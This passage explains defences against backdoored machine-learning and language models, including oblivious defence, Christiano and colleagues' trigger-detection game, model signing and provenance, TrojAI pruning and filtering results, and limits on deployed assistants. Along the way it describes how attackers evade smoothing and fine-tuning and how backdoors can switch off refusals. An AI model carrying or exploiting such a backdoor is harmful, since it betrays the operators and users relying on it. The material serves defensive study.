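*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. It compares the defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The defence relies on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

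Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo n but gives the wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. A user can still add x and y reliably without finding out which inputs fail. The user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the majority answer from 101 runs would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

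Likewise, a poisoned model is accurate on most inputs but wrong on those the attacker has chosen. The defence works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, rather than relying on its direct answer. This is possible only if the correct answers follow a pattern that connects one input to another.

The simplest case in the 2024 paper is a task whose correct answer is close to a linear function of n input values. The defence chooses two random points on a line through the suspicious input and queries the model at both. It extends the line between the two answers to predict the answer for the suspicious input, then repeats this and takes the median of the predictions. The method needs no labelled data and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to n.

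However, this method amplifies small errors. In high-dimensional spaces, the random points tend to lie close together and far from the suspicious input. If two points are at distances of 0.98 and 1.00 from it, errors of 0.001 in their answers can become an error of about 0.1 in the prediction. In general, the error grows roughly in proportion to n. A second version reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and prevents the attacker from pushing predictions consistently in one direction, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the noise in the true labels.

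For some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the researchers can produce an entire clean model. The clean model's distribution is almost the same whichever accurate model the supplier provided, so the attacker has essentially no influence over the clean model.

These guarantees hold even if the supplier is dishonest. The buyer can check the model's average accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, but has to assume that the task has the right mathematical form and that inputs follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that writing code or answering questions has such a form. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

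A related defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. The 2022 paper proved that this stops small changes to an input from causing large changes in the answer. The smoothed model stays accurate if the task is smooth enough, but more smoothing means more error. An attacker who knows the amount of smoothing can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, which makes the average wrong too. The defence for linear tasks avoids this by querying the model at points across the whole input space.

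### Catching a triggered input

An operator who can recognise the input that activates a backdoor may not need to know whether the model is poisoned. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the problem of recognising such inputs as a different game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a poisoned classifier that disagrees with the original on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the poisoned classifier with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The defender can see the whole classifier and draw as many ordinary inputs as needed.

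With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(V · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. V is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers that the attacker may use, meaning the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier with 99 inputs has a VC dimension of 100.

Suppose V is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 100,000 random inputs with the suspect classifier, learns from them and predicts the answer for the suspicious input. There is at most a 10% chance that any of the 100,000 comes from the part the attacker changed. If none does, the prediction is wrong at most 0.1% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction and rejects the input if that prediction differs from the classifier's answer.

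If ε were one in 100, V · ε would be 1 and the guarantee could be no better than guessing. VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

The theorem depends on the trigger being random. Suppose every allowed classifier outputs "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could start with the classifier that outputs "yes" on it, then move the "yes" to a different input. The defender would see a classifier output "no" on an input, as a clean classifier does on nearly every input. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the theorem does not directly protect against them.

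The guarantee narrows further when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently defend any class of classifiers it can efficiently learn. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, checking an input takes about as long as running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size, a class that includes neural networks. Some smaller class of networks might still be defensible.

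### Signed models and provenance records

To sign a model, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The user computes the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the file after it was signed, the check fails. This protects against an intruder who replaces a model on a public hub. It also exposes an imitation uploaded under a similar name, as long as the user knows which key belongs to the real publisher.

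A provenance record goes further by listing the base model, datasets and code behind a model, ideally with a hash and a signature for each step. The company in the earlier example could use it to find the exact base model that the second party fine-tuned and compare that with the model it received. If somebody later discovered poison in a dataset, the company could check whether its model was trained on that data. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one part of a layered defence.

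Signatures and provenance records don't have a detection rate like a scanner's. A signature check detects essentially any change made to a model after signing, but it can't detect a backdoor planted earlier. An accurate provenance record can list a dataset that nobody knows is poisoned, and a dishonest publisher can sign a false record.

A publisher could replace some of this trust with a mathematical proof that training followed the stated steps. The 2022 theorems show why the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, provided at least one server is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also requires the buyer to specify the algorithm and data, so it is much less useful to a buyer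 who hired the supplier for its expertise.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

A buyer can try to repair every downloaded model without first deciding whether it is poisoned. TrojAI measured such repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × U₁/U₀,

where A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and U₀ and U₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For clean models the first factor is 1. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but cost 19% of the accuracy would get the same score, so a buyer needs to see both parts.

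In TrojAI's 2024 test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. After pruning, the attack success rate was 24%, and accuracy was 71% for poisoned models and 51% for clean ones. Most downloads are presumably clean, so a buyer who pruned every model this way would mostly damage clean models.

TrojAI's teams also developed more elaborate repairs. SEAM trains a classifier on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Tele-LoRA, for language models, predicts a small set of extra weights that should suppress a backdoor. It is trained on models with known backdoors, so it may work less well on unfamiliar kinds.

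Recent papers report much better results than simple pruning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing 0.1% of a language model's neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of normal performance on average. A 95% cut would lower an attack success rate of 70% to 3.5%. The method looks for tokens that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, so it is best suited to backdoors that switch off refusals. It may not work on a backdoor that inserts security holes into ordinary code.

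*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which the researchers say removes older backdoors too. They report that attacks then succeed about 1% of the time and that accuracy on clean inputs is about 99%. The method resembles Huang and colleagues' use of a harmless backdoor to overwrite an unknown one. Rachapudi and colleagues' detection step compares the suspect model with a clean reference model, although they criticise other defences for needing one.

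A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check such figures on a downloaded model. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. The repairs tested in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that none of the backdoor is left.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent cannot change. Fine-tuning would not remove a backdoor from such a network. But it would not change the network's behaviour in any other way either, so a user who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice.

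### Filtering inputs

A filter can reject suspicious inputs, alter them to disrupt a trigger, or correct internal activations before the model produces an output. SRI built a filter for TrojAI that can reject inputs or correct activations. It compares the activations for a new image with those for reference images. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned.

With 300 reference images, the version that rejects inputs reduced attack success to 20%. Accuracy was 84% on poisoned models and 91% on clean ones, and fidelity was 0.79. The version that corrects activations did better, with an attack success rate of 7% and accuracy of 96% on poisoned models and 98% on clean ones. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.97 in their results table but 0.94 in the text.

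Even with a 7% success rate per attempt, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter also depends on suitable reference images. In another test, using reference images from a different domain raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 97% to 90%.

Simpler filters make stronger assumptions about the trigger. Boston University's team blurred images because many triggers contain fine detail, but blurring would barely affect a trigger that changes the whole picture smoothly. Filters for language models must handle triggers such as a topic or a date, which look like normal parts of a request. Activation monitors can catch some of these, but in Boisvert and colleagues' tests on agents, such monitors also easily flagged legitimate work.

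Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a lightweight filter to reject suspicious inputs immediately and then using those inputs to repair the model more slowly. The rejected inputs would give defenders examples of possible triggers, which they rarely have before deployment. The combination would not help against triggers that the filter misses.

### Limiting what a deployed model can do

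An operator can also assume that the model may be poisoned and restrict the harm it could cause. If an assistant only needs to summarise documents, the operator can withhold its access to email and payments. If it needs to make payments, the operator can limit each one to £500 and allow no more than ten a day. These limits must be enforced by separate software that the model cannot change. A backdoor could then cost the operator at most £5,000 a day through payments, whatever its trigger and however well it evades detection.

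This calculation gives the largest possible loss, not how much the limit reduces the chance of an attack. Logs and human approval can help stop or shorten an attack, but a person who approves hundreds of routine requests may miss a harmful one.

Limits also don't prevent harm that the model can cause through its permitted work. A coding assistant with no network access can still write a program with a security hole, and the damage begins when somebody else runs it. An assistant that may email only approved customers can still send one customer another's private information. The operator therefore has to check the model's output as well as its actions, but some harmful output, such as slightly biased advice, is hard to recognise from a single answer.
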